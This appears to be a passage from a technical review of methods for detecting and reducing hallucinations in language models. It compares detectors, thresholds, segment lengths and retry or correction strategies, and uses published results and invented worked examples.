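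This supports checking claims with separate questions, as HalluSE does. Fan and colleagues measured how often a model's separate answers agreed with what it had written. For a Mistral model, the agreement score was 0.91 on LongFact but 0.68 on FActScore's biographies, which include many lesser-known people. For GPT-4o, the scores were 0.97 and 0.93. Their detector combines these separate questions with a comparison between complete answers, and treats a claim as more doubtful if the claims shortly before it failed. Comparing complete answers worked better than using only the entropy of the short answers, both in their tests on biographies and in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues. So false biographies that agree with each other are a weakness of comparing complete answers, but they don't seem common enough to make it the worse method overall.

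The remaining premise is that a detector can measure the instability. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest measurements, the probability and entropy of the tokens in each claim. They took 223 true and 223 false claims from long answers by Llama 3 8B and averaged these measurements over all the tokens, over the least certain tokens, and over only the tokens that name people or things. None of the averages separated true claims from false ones better than guessing, which the researchers attributed to the many ways of wording the same claim. In tests by Obeso and colleagues with a larger model, perplexity did better than guessing but was still too weak to rely on.

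In a larger test on LongFact, Qin and colleagues compared detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims accepted and the share of false claims rejected. A probe scored 74.4%, a version of the model trained to judge claims scored 76.1%, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares a claim with 20 other samples, scored 69.1%. If the trained model makes both kinds of error equally often, m and f are both about 0.24. That is slightly worse than in the worked cases, and would leave 17% of segments false on the familiar subject and 74% on the obscure one.

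Probes also catch some of the errors that the model repeats. Tan and colleagues tested several detectors on science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

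Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. The probe did much better, but its score still fell by 0.13, so a model's activations when it is confidently wrong look more like its activations when it is right.

The second model helps because models tend to make different self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, applied this to semantic entropy by pooling answers from several models. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% detected errors better than their best member did alone with the same total number of samples, but the average gain in AUROC was only 1.8%. Their tests used mathematics and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well pooling works on biographies.

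### How rejection selects for hidden errors

A single miss rate treats all false drafts alike. In practice a detector catches some errors nearly every time and others almost never, and the loop changes the balance between them. Here is a made-up case in which the model has one false belief that it repeats and otherwise guesses:

| Draft | Share of drafts | Chance of passing | Share of accepted segments |
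|---|---|---|---|
| True | 30% | 0.80 | 66% |
| False, different every time | 60% | 0.05 | 8% |
| False, the same every time | 10% | 0.95 | 26% |

The repeated error makes up one in seven false drafts but three in four of the false segments that get through. Retries give it more chances, so it enters the answer about 26% of the time with a budget of ten drafts, compared with 9.5% with a budget of one. Retries also make true statements more likely to enter the answer, but the false ones that remain are mostly ones the detector can't catch.

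Running the same detector again on the accepted text does little to remove the false segments that remain. In the example, the first check stops 82% of false drafts, but a second check, even with fresh samples, would stop only 27% of those that passed the first.

Repeating the check before accepting a draft works only if the detector's mistakes vary from one check to the next. Suppose it misses 20% of false drafts, and the system takes a majority vote of three checks. The miss rate falls to 10.4% if the mistakes are independent, but stays at 20% if the detector misses the same drafts every time.

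Iyengar found both patterns in data from eight language models acting as judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra judgements gained almost nothing. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judgements reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 1.2 to 4.8 points. Extra judgements make accepted text less accurate whenever they multiply the acceptance rate of false drafts by a larger factor than that of true drafts.

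### Choosing a threshold

Retries at a fixed threshold don't lower the error rate, but a stricter threshold can, at the price of more drafts. How much it helps depends on how the detector ranks its least suspect drafts, which the AUROC doesn't show. These three made-up yes/no detectors all have an AUROC of 0.8:

| Detector | Misses | False alarms | False segments, h = 0.4 | False segments, h = 0.9 | Drafts, h = 0.9 |
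|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 0% | 21% | 78% | 2.2 |
| Balanced | 20% | 20% | 14% | 69% | 3.8 |
| Strict | 2% | 38% | 2% | 23% | 12.5 |

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the accuracy of rejection sampling on a given question depends only on the model's own accuracy and the detector's ROC curve. The ROC curve plots the share of true drafts accepted against the share of false drafts accepted at every threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is enough to predict the accuracy of best-of-two, which would be the same for all three detectors. The accuracy of rejection sampling at a strict threshold depends instead on the corner of the curve where the detector accepts very few drafts.

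The slope of the ROC curve in that corner limits how much rejection sampling can reduce errors. For semantic entropy, the strictest threshold accepts a claim only if all the sampled answers agree. Suppose they agree for 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, which gives a slope of 6. The error rate is then 10% on the familiar subject and 60% on the obscure one, and no threshold can lower it further. There is no such limit only if some threshold accepts true drafts and no false ones. Best-of-N reaches the same limit when N is very large, but rejection sampling does at least as well for the same average number of drafts if the ROC curve has no dips.

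Dorner and colleagues prove that results from a small number of drafts can't show whether accuracy will eventually become perfect or fall to zero as more drafts are added. If the detector's ROC curve has no dips, accuracy can't fall, but it may still either stop improving or become perfect. They saw a mild version of this problem when a small Qwen model answered school mathematics questions and two larger models, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, scored the answers. Both detectors gave the same accuracy at first, and a gap appeared only with more drafts.

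One way to choose a threshold is to limit false alarms. In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) compare each new score with scores from examples known to be sound. If 4 of 99 sound examples look at least as suspect as the new one, its p-value is (1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 99) = 0.05. With a single score, rejecting whenever the p-value is 0.05 or less keeps the false alarm rate to about 5%. Their method combines several scores and applies a stricter limit to each, because each extra score adds a chance of a false alarm. With enough sound examples, the false alarm rate stays below the chosen level with high probability.

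This controls false alarms, which matter less than misses in a rejection loop. In the familiar case, halving the false alarm rate reduces the share of false segments from 14% to 13%, while halving the miss rate reduces it to 8%. Detectors with the same false alarm rate can also have very different miss rates. With h at 0.4 and a false alarm rate of 10%, the miss rates that Obeso and colleagues measured would leave 31% of entities false with semantic entropy and 17% with their best probe. A system meant to limit false text would need a similar calibration on examples known to be false. It would also need an estimate of h for each kind of subject, because keeping the error rate at 10% allows m ÷ (1 − f) to be as high as 0.17 on the familiar subject but only 0.012 on the obscure one.

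The right threshold also depends on how many drafts the system can generate. Iyengar studied AI agents fixing reported software bugs, with a language model estimating whether each fix was correct. When the agent had only one attempt, requiring an estimate of at least 0.5 lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the detector rejected correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. The best policy was no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

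A threshold may need resetting when the writing model changes. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed wrong answers by Llama 3.1 70B more often than wrong answers by the 8-billion-parameter version. After Iyengar adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each writing model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had scored higher, whether right or wrong.

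### Small biases in a long answer

The error-rate formula treats each segment separately, so it leaves out biases that build up over a long text, as in the example of a detector that slightly favours one letter. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distortion in that example grows at least in proportion to the square root of the text's length, until the text bears little resemblance to the target. A text four times as long is about twice as distorted. A detector that slightly favours vague sentences could distort a biography in the same way.

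Rohatgi and colleagues' full guarantee for their backtracking algorithm, VGB, depends on an exact check of the finished text, which is not available for the facts in a biography. They prove a weaker guarantee for such cases: if the estimates are accurate on average over the text that an ideal sampler would write, VGB still gives nearly every good answer a reasonable share of the probability it should have. VGB may also produce bad answers, so the system would need to choose among several finished texts. The number of steps in this guarantee grows with the fifth power of the number of segments.

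VGB's measured gains on natural tasks were modest. In one experiment, a small Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, and the researchers compared only the correct outputs to see whether each method kept the right variety. The error in the distribution of lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for stepwise rejection. Stepwise rejection did slightly better on the types of test case, but the difference was within the margin of error. VGB usually took more computation.

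### When the drafts change

That proof assumes the detector is accurate on the text an ideal sampler would write. This matters for testing any detector, because researchers usually test detectors on a model's ordinary answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a detector is only guaranteed to be accurate on average over ordinary text, no efficient sampling method can guarantee good results.

Testing a detector on ordinary drafts can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. On a very obscure subject, 99.8% of drafts contain errors that the detector always rejects, 0.1% are true and pass, and 0.1% are false and also pass. The detector is right about 99.9% of ordinary drafts because the errors it misses are so rare, but those errors make up half of what the loop accepts once the other 99.8% of drafts are rejected.

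The loop also changes the drafts. The model may write a second draft at a higher temperature, or with the rejected sentence still in its context, as in SHARS. Later segments follow text that the detector has already filtered, and Chakrabarti's measurements suggest that any error it missed may make later errors harder to detect.

No study described here measures how much less accurate a detector is on resampled text than on ordinary text, but tests of detectors trained on one subject and used on another give some idea. A probe that Qin and colleagues trained on biographies had a balanced accuracy of 77.0% on other biographies. A probe trained on LongFact's broader topics scored 71.1% on those biographies, slightly below the 71.9% of SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training. With the same change in training data, the model trained to judge claims fell from 78.2% to 74.7%.

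Developers can avoid relying on such comparisons by testing the detector inside the loop. They would run it with the settings they intend to use, save the accepted and rejected drafts, and have people check a sample of each. The accepted sample gives the error rate without separate estimates of h, m and f. The rejected sample shows how many accurate segments the detector rejects.

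## How long a segment should be

A detector's error rates also depend on how much text it judges at a time. Discarding a short segment wastes little computation, but the segment may end before it contains a statement the detector can check. Longer segments contain complete statements, but often mix true and false ones, which the system has to accept or reject together.

### One sentence at four lengths

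The sentence "Edda Marwick was a Scottish architect who died in 2004" makes three claims, and only the one about her profession is false. A system that checks every token can stop at "architect" and redraft one word. But "was" and "a" contain no claim to check, and even "architect" might have continued as "architect's daughter". If the segment is the phrase "a Scottish architect", rejecting it discards three words, including the true claim about her nationality, which the next draft will probably repeat.

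By the end of a sentence with three claims, all three are complete. If one is false, rejecting the sentence also discards the two true ones, unless the system rewrites sentences that mix true and false claims, as SHARS does. If the segment is a passage of five three-claim sentences, one false word can lead the system to discard fourteen true claims.

Longer segments also weaken the check. Suppose each claim is independently true with probability 0.7, and the detector accepts 20% of segments that contain any false claim and rejects 20% of those that are entirely true.

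| Segment | Drafts that are entirely true | Drafts per accepted segment | False claims in accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim | 70% | 1.6 | 10% |
| Sentence with three claims | 34% | 2.5 | 15% |
| Passage with fifteen claims | 0.5% | 4.9 | 30% |

Checking whole passages achieves almost nothing here, because 30% of the claims were false to begin with. Hardly any passage is entirely true, so nearly every passage that passes the check contains a false claim. The last row may be too pessimistic, since a passage with five false claims is probably easier to recognise than one with a single false claim.

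The table also assumes that the detector is as accurate on single claims as on sentences. If its error rates on single claims were 29% instead of 20%, checking claim by claim would leave as many false claims as checking sentence by sentence. The best segment length therefore depends on how quickly a detector loses accuracy as segments get shorter.

### A few tokens at a time

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, use a large language model to check a small one from the same family every few tokens. In their tests the small model writes three tokens, and the system compares the probabilities that the two models give to each. The score for the window is

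r = Σ w × (large model's probability ÷ small model's probability)

where the sum runs over the tokens in the window. A ratio well below 1 means that the small model is much more confident in the token than the large one. The weight w is 1 divided by the number of tokens before it, so early tokens count for more, on the reasoning that later text builds on them. The window passes if r, capped at 1, exceeds γ₀ × Σ w, where γ₀ is a setting between 0 and 1.

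The weights appear on both sides, so they largely cancel. After 50 tokens, the three weights are 1/50, 1/51 and 1/52, and the rule amounts to checking whether the average ratio exceeds γ₀. The check is therefore barely stricter early in an answer than late.

Even in a segment of three tokens, an average can hide a false word. Suppose the window is "a Scottish architect", and "architect" is false. Both models give the first two words the same probabilities, but the small model gives "architect" a probability of 0.5 and the large model gives it 0.05. The ratios of the large model's probabilities to the small model's are 1, 1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.7, so the window fails if γ₀ is 0.8. But if the large model had given "Scottish" twice the probability that the small model did, the ratios would be 1, 2 and 0.1, and the window would pass with an average of 1.03.

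When a window fails, the system returns to its start and searches for a replacement:

1. It extends the text with each of the small model's two most probable next tokens.
2. It scores the resulting texts with the same ratio and keeps the best two.
3. It repeats this for the second and third tokens, extending both texts each time.
4. It adds the best of the final candidates to the answer and goes on writing.

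The search always returns a replacement, and the published algorithm doesn't test it against the threshold again. The search also tries only the small model's top two words, so it could find "botanist" if that ranked second after "architect", but not if it ranked third.

The tests used trivia questions (TriviaQA and NQ-Open) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers with greedy decoding and then with Monitoring Decoding:

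| Small model | Large model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | 64.8 → 72.1 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 24.2 → 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 72.4 → 80.8 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 81.4 → 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | 54.0 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 31.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

Five competing methods, including DoLa and self-refinement, did worse than Monitoring Decoding in all of these comparisons. On GSM8K, none improved on greedy decoding. But those methods used only the small model, while Monitoring Decoding also used a model about nine to fourteen times as large.

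The obvious alternative is to let the large model answer alone. Chang and colleagues don't report the large models' scores on their own, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between the small and large models their method closes. Monitoring Decoding would have closed about two-thirds of the gap if Gemma 2 27B could solve 90% of the GSM8K problems by itself, and nearly all of it if Gemma 2 27B could solve only 80%.

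Speculative decoding would be a demanding comparison for Monitoring Decoding, because it uses the same pair of models and reproduces the large model's distribution of answers. Monitoring Decoding has to be either more accurate than the large model or faster than speculative decoding to be worth using. It could be more accurate if the two models make different errors, but models from one family may well make many of the same ones.

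Chang and colleagues argue that a small number of crucial tokens cause most hallucinations. Yet their system regenerated between 10% and 39% of the tokens, depending on the model and the test. Some of these changes were probably unrelated to facts, because the ratio also falls when the large model merely assigns a higher probability to another wording.

DESCAPE, a system by Ryu and colleagues, also intervenes at individual tokens but needs no second model. It uses a signal inside the writing model that spikes more often at hallucinated tokens than at factual ones.

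### Fixed blocks and cuts at uncertain points

Somewhat longer segments give a detector more text to evaluate. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) divides answers of up to 128 tokens into four blocks of 32, each about the length of a sentence. A reward model scores the text up to the end of each block, and the system accepts or redrafts the block using the same kind of probabilistic rule as Cascade Reward Sampling. The required score rises from one block to the next. After 20 failed drafts, the system accepts the block anyway.

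A judging model rated answers for harmlessness or positive tone in 18 comparisons across six models and three sets of prompts. STARS beat ordinary sampling in every comparison, winning 53% to 76% of the decided contests. Best-of-10 did about as well as STARS, which came out ahead in 10 of the 18 comparisons. Rejecting blocks early therefore brought no clear gain in quality over choosing among whole answers.

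Fixed blocks are less suitable for checking facts. A reward model can often recognise an insult or a cheerful tone in half a sentence, but an unfinished claim such as "Marwick was born in" is neither true nor false. If the block ends there, a fact checker has to pass it, and the claim can't be checked until the next block. Forced acceptance is also more harmful with facts, because it puts text into the answer that the detector has rejected 20 times.

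Cascade Reward Sampling uses the model's uncertainty to decide where each segment ends. Before each token, it computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, using the same formula as semantic entropy but with single tokens instead of groups of answers. When the entropy reaches a threshold, the system ends the segment just before the uncertain token. Li, Wang and colleagues reason that uncertainty is usually low in the middle of a unit of meaning and higher at the start of the next one. They limit segments to 32 tokens and recommend a threshold that divides each answer into 5 to 10 segments.

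Their measurements with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, for answers of up to 128 tokens, show the cost of going to either extreme:

| What the reward model scores | Language-model runs per answer | Reward-model runs per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every candidate token | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| Segments cut at uncertain points | 833 | 39 | 76 |
| Complete answers, best of 20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |

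Scoring 40 candidates for every token took about as long as writing 20 complete answers and keeping one. The two methods also select text differently, so segment length doesn't explain the whole difference between them.

Li, Wang and colleagues also replaced the uncertainty rule with a simpler one that ended a segment at every full stop. With a Mistral model, sentence-length segments scored slightly higher than uncertainty-based ones when judged by GPT-4 (7.80 out of 10 compared with 7.66) and Claude 3 (8.19 compared with 8.12). But they needed 55% more language-model runs, perhaps because each rejection discarded more text. So shorter segments mainly saved computation and did not improve the answers.

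The saving from moderate segments should carry over to fact checking, but the uncertainty rule could help or hurt. In factual prose, the uncertain token is often the fact itself. The system might cut after "Marwick was a Scottish" and redraft only the profession, which keeps the true claim about her nationality. But after "Marwick was born in", every draft has to supply a place or a year, even if the model has learned neither. Rejecting the whole sentence would let the model write about something else. And when the model assigns high probability to a false claim, the entropy stays low, so there may be no cut near the error.

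### Checking at several lengths

A system can also combine several lengths, checking quickly at each token and more thoroughly later. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) does this in three stages.

Each candidate token first gets a score that combines its similarity to the accepted text with the model's own confidence:

score = 0.6 × similarity + 0.4 × probability

The system compares the model's activations at each token with their average over the tokens accepted so far, and the token fails if the similarity is below 0.4. Tokens that pass form segments. A segment's score combines its token scores, how smoothly the activations change from one token to the next, and the segment's similarity to the user's input. The system accepts segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. If a segment scores between these thresholds, the system rewrites the lowest-scoring token and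 its two neighbours, up to three times.

Finally, the system assembles segments into complete answers and scores each one for factual and logical consistency. If an answer scores too low, the system tries again, and if it runs out of attempts, it replies that it cannot answer.

Zhu and colleagues removed one part at a time and tested the rest on two sets of questions about supplied passages. F1 in this test measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer:

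| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 56.2 |
| Without whole-answer checks | 52.1 |
| Without segment checks | 49.7 |
| Without the special prompt | 43.9 |
| Without token checks | 37.3 |

The token checks appear to contribute most, but the comparison is biased in their favour because token scores also make up half of each segment's score. Removing the prompt, which tells the model to rely on the supplied text and use a standard answer format, lowered scores more than removing either of the later checks. The unmodified Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.5 on the same two sets, so the prompt doesn't account for the whole gain.

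A more basic reason to doubt the token score as a test of truth is that it favours text that is fluent and on topic, even when that text is false. Suppose "architect" has a probability of 0.5 and "botanist" 0.3, and both have a similarity of 0.8 to the earlier text. Their scores are 0.68 and 0.60, so both pass, and the false word, "architect", scores higher. The formula can help a model stay close to a supplied passage, but it is much less useful when the model is writing from memory.

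In long reasoning, it may be necessary to check everything written so far as well as each step. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats hallucination as a condition that develops as the reasoning proceeds, not as a set of separate local errors. For instance, if an early step identifies the wrong person, each later step may follow correctly from the one before, but the whole argument will still be about the wrong person. The paper's method scores both individual steps and the reasoning up to that point. Using these scores to regenerate text is left to future work.

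### Whole passages

With the longest segments, the system waits for a complete answer. Gunjal, Yin and Bas tested this in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, using descriptions of photographs by InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Annotators marked the accurate and inaccurate parts of 16,000 descriptions, and the researchers trained detectors on these labels.

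A detector that classified whole sentences as accurate or inaccurate was right 79.2% of the time, while one that classified smaller parts of sentences was right 83.9%. The finer detector had an unrealistic advantage, because the annotators had already marked where each part began and ended. Those boundaries are much harder for software to find than full stops, and the researchers had no method for finding them in unlabelled text, so they couldn't use the finer detector to choose among new descriptions.

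For the selection itself, they averaged a sentence-level detector's scores over each description and kept the best of 16 or 64. People then checked descriptions of 50 images and measured the share of the factual content that was accurate:

| Model and method | Accurate content |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, one description | 71% |
| InstructBLIP, best of 16 | 82% |
| InstructBLIP, best of 64 | 87% |
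| InstructBLIP, worst of 64 | 53% |
| mPLUG-Owl, one description | 48% |
| mPLUG-Owl, best of 16 | 71% |

Selecting whole passages can therefore remove many errors, including those made by a model whose text the detector wasn't trained on. But going from 16 to 64 descriptions quadrupled the amount of text generated for a gain of five points, and 13% of the content was still wrong. If each description had five sentences, each accurate with probability 0.71 independently of the others, 64 descriptions would almost certainly include one with no errors. Either the detector often failed to pick the best description, or the same errors appeared in most of the descriptions of an image. Smaller segments alone would not solve either problem.

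Gunjal and colleagues found that few sentences in these image descriptions were only partly inaccurate, but Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed true and false claims. A sentence is therefore a better unit for simple image descriptions than for dense biographies, where rejecting a sentence often discards something true.

Waiting until the end can also make a false claim harder to check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a chain of AI agents in which each agent reworks the previous one's output, so a raw figure at the first stage becomes part of an approved conclusion by the fourth. Running the same checking tools at every hand-over, instead of only at the end, reduced the share of hallucinations that survived by 42.2 percentage points. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the hallucinations, while they were still bare numbers that software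 could match against reference values. A single model writing a biography doesn't rework its claims this way, so checking early may help less there.

### Matching the length to the detector

The shortest workable segment depends on what the detector reads. A phrase is enough for an entity probe. Detectors that need a complete claim work better on sentences, because the end of a sentence is the first point simple software can identify where a claim is likely to be complete.

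Attention-based detectors need less text than that, but more than one token. When a language model computes its next token, each of its attention heads gives a weight to every earlier token, which determines how much that token contributes. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use these weights to detect when a model departs from a document it is supposed to follow. For each head, they calculate

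lookback ratio = average weight on the document ÷ (average weight on the document + average weight on the new text)

If a head gives document tokens an average weight of 0.002 and tokens of the answer 0.006, the ratio is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.006), or 0.25. A linear classifier combines the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B, averaged over the segment. The model computes these weights before it picks the next token, so they are the same whichever token it picks. The classifier therefore can't use them to choose between "architect" and "botanist" until the model has written at least one token beyond each.

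Where a segment starts and ends matters as well as its length. When Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on questions and tested it on summaries, its AUROC was 0.85 on stretches of text that annotators had marked as entirely sound or entirely hallucinated. It fell to 0.66 on arbitrary eight-token windows, many of which contained both sound and hallucinated text.

To reduce hallucinations, their system drafts eight candidates for the next chunk of text and keeps the one that the classifier rates highest. They tried chunks of 4, 8 and 16 tokens with the same writing model and several detectors, which comes close to varying length with all else fixed. The cells give the percentage of correct answers for the three lengths in that order:

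| Detector | Summaries | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Lookback Lens | 53.2, 58.6, 57.7 | 75.4, 74.2, 74.3 |
| Model that compares the text with the document | 57.3, 59.0, 62.1 | 73.7, 74.2, 74.4 |
| Probe on the 28th layer's activations | 47.2, 48.9, 47.1 | 72.9, 73.0, 74.1 |

The model that reads the text itself improved steadily on summaries as the chunks grew, by 4.8 points in total, which fits the idea that such a detector needs something close to a complete statement. Lookback Lens also did better on summaries with 8 or 16 tokens than with 4. On questions it did slightly better with 4, but the difference is small enough to be chance. No length was consistently best for the probe. With eight candidates each time, the amount of drafted text is roughly the same at every length, but with shorter chunks the detector chooses more often per answer, which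 may partly make up for judging each chunk less accurately.

Even 16 tokens is shorter than many sentences, and the models in this test had a document to follow. A more useful test for systems such as SHARS would compare phrases, sentences and paragraphs in answers written from memory, with the same detector and the same amount of drafting. Quamar and colleagues tested only 32-token blocks, and the full-stop experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues measured preference instead of accuracy. Until someone runs such a test, the case for the sentence as the standard unit is mainly practical. Sentences are easy to find and usually contain complete claims, and rejecting one discards only a line or two of text.

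## Retries, corrections and stopping after a rejection

The simplest response to a rejection is to draft again from the same position, but the model then tends to write the same thing. If it gives "architect" a probability of 0.9, there is a 73% chance that its next three drafts about Marwick's profession will all repeat "architect". Most systems therefore change something before the next draft, or have the model correct the rejected text, and give up on the segment if that fails.

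### Why plain retries recover so little

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often plain retries succeed. Three small Qwen3 models wrote questions and answers based on contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, for use as training data. One check compared each answer with its source passage, and another scored its quality. About 58% of the samples passed both checks at the first attempt. For the rest, the model wrote up to five new answers from the same prompt, which rescued only 25% to 36% of the failed samples. If each new answer had had a 58% chance of passing, five attempts would have rescued 99%.

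As with the mathematics problems in Iyengar's study, the remaining samples are mostly ones the model keeps getting wrong. The researchers had also planted faults in about a fifth of the samples. Some of these faults were in the question itself, and a new answer may not help in those cases.

### Changing the temperature or the prompt

Whether to raise or lower the temperature depends on why the draft failed. If the model gives "architect" a probability of 0.7 and the correct word, "botanist", 0.3, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of "botanist" to 0.40, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the chance to 0.16. If the probabilities are reversed, the false draft was an unlucky sample, and lowering the temperature to 0.5 increases the chance of "botanist" from 0.70 to 0.84. A higher temperature also makes other wrong professions more likely.

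CuratorKIT, a data-filtering program that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe in a companion paper, uses the detector's score to guess which case applies. A judging model rates how well the source supports each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and by default the program rejects anything below 0.7. It treats a rejected answer that scores 0.5 or more as a near miss and redrafts it at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5. It takes a lower score as a sign that the model ignored the source, so it first tries a stricter prompt that ties the answer to the passage. If these attempts fail, it adapts the prompt to the subject or rewrites the question. It allows at most five model calls per rejected sample, then discards the sample and logs the reason. A separate step rewrites answers that fail the quality check.

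This kind of repair recovered 33% of rejected samples for the smallest model and 66% and 73% for the two larger ones. These figures slightly overstate how well it removes hallucinations, because more than half of the extra samples for the larger models came from the rewrites for quality. On the source check alone, though, about nine in ten of the larger models' rejected samples eventually led to a version that passed.

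A sample can pass the check and still be false, and the study gives little evidence of how often this happens. It reports that the repair system caught 89% of the planted faults with the largest model, compared with 49% for plain retries. It also lists 29% of ordinary samples as rejected. Together, these rates imply that the system rejected about 41% of all samples, but it accepted 88.5%. The 89% and 29% fit the rejections before repair, so they don't show how many planted faults the system accepted after repair.

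### Going back to the last confident phrase

*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) combines several changes in REVERSE, a system for models that describe images and answer questions about them. The same model writes the text and detects hallucinations in it. The researchers added three special tokens to its vocabulary. One opens a key phrase, such as the name of an object, and the other two close it, marking the phrase as confident or unconfident.

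The data for teaching the model to use these marks came from existing questions and answers about images, in which simple rules and GPT-4o-mini replaced correct phrases with wrong ones. It contains 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million false ones. If a picture shows a red plastic cup, a false answer might say "a green glass bottle", followed by the unconfident mark. Training skips the words inside the false phrase, so the model learns to mark the phrase as doubtful without learning to write it. Each false answer ends at the mark so that the model doesn't learn to continue from an error.

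When the model writes, the system monitors the probability of the unconfident mark. This probability is usually low even after a false phrase, so waiting for the model to write the mark would miss most errors. Instead, the system intervenes when the probability reaches 0.003 for the LLaVA models in the tests, or 0.01 for Qwen2.5-VL. It then works as follows:

1. It deletes everything after the last confident mark and drafts again.
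2. With each retry it raises the temperature, to at most 0.5 above the starting value. Wu and colleagues give the step as 0.1 in their description and 0.05 in their algorithm.
3. It rewrites the user's question by adding a hint that lists the phrases that may be wrong. The description presents this as a stronger measure for when resampling fails, but the algorithm adds the hint at every retry.
4. After 10 failures in a row, it goes back to the end of the previous sentence, in case the trouble started earlier.
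5. After 50 retries in the whole answer, it keeps the text and tells the user that it found a hallucination it couldn't correct.

The system doesn't ban the words it has rejected. Wu and colleagues found that banning them also blocks harmless words such as "a" and "the" and makes the text awkward.

The tests started from temperature 0, so the highest setting was 0.5, which still favours probable words more than sampling from the model's unadjusted probabilities would. If a wrong phrase has a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1, the model writes the wrong one 99% of the time at 0.5. For an error like that, the hint and the longer step back are more likely to help than raising the temperature.

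The researchers added the parts of REVERSE one at a time to LLaVA-v1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and had it describe images from a test set called AMBER:

| Version | Objects mentioned that aren't in the image | Objects in the image that the text mentions | Descriptions with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8% | 51.0% | 36.4% |
| Special training only | 7.2% | 53.2% | 36.3% |
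| Training and retries | 6.0% | 51.0% | 30.5% |
| Training, retries and hints | 6.0% | 52.2% | 30.4% |
| The same with a threshold of 0.0003 | 4.0% | 26.9% | 10.2% |

Retries account for most of the reduction in errors. The hints didn't reduce errors further, but they recovered some of the detail that the retries had removed. The stricter threshold cut the share of false objects by a third, but it also removed half of the correct ones.

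REVERSE's gains over other methods are modest. On a second set of images, 10.3% of the objects that LLaVA-v1.5 mentioned with REVERSE were false, compared with 15.4% for the original model and 11.0% for the best competing method. The difference between REVERSE and that competing method is within the margin of error. On AMBER, a method that trains the model to stop writing sooner produced a smaller share of false objects (5.1%) than REVERSE at its normal threshold, and mentioned only slightly fewer of the real ones (49.1%). With Qwen2.5-VL, REVERSE lowered the share of false objects on AMBER only from 7.7% to 7.5%. It also brought no clear gain on yes/no questions, where a retry has few alternatives to choose from.

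### Correcting the sentence instead of redrafting it

Redrafting a rejected sentence discards the information found while checking it. If a search has shown that Marwick was a botanist, it makes more sense to put "botanist" into the sentence than to resample until the model happens to write it. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) describes a system that does this after every sentence.

EVER first has the model list the concepts in the new sentence that could be wrong, such as dates, numbers, jobs and places. The model then turns each concept into a yes/no question, such as "Was Edda Marwick an architect?" For each question, it writes out its reasoning and then answers "true", "false" or "not enough information". It can answer from memory or from web search results.

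If the answer is "False", the evidence contradicts the detail, and the model changes the detail to match the evidence. If the answer is "Not enough information", the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the detail, and the model rewrites the whole sentence with the problem and the evidence in the prompt. EVER then checks the new version and repeats the correction if a contradiction remains. If a detail still lacks evidence, EVER marks the sentence "not sure" in a long answer, or declines to answer a short question.

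Extra rounds of correction barely changed factual precision. When GPT-3.5 Turbo used search to check the biographies it wrote, precision was 94.5% after one round, 94.7% after two, 95.2% after three and 93.8% after four. A score that high leaves little to correct, so a weaker model might benefit more from a second round.

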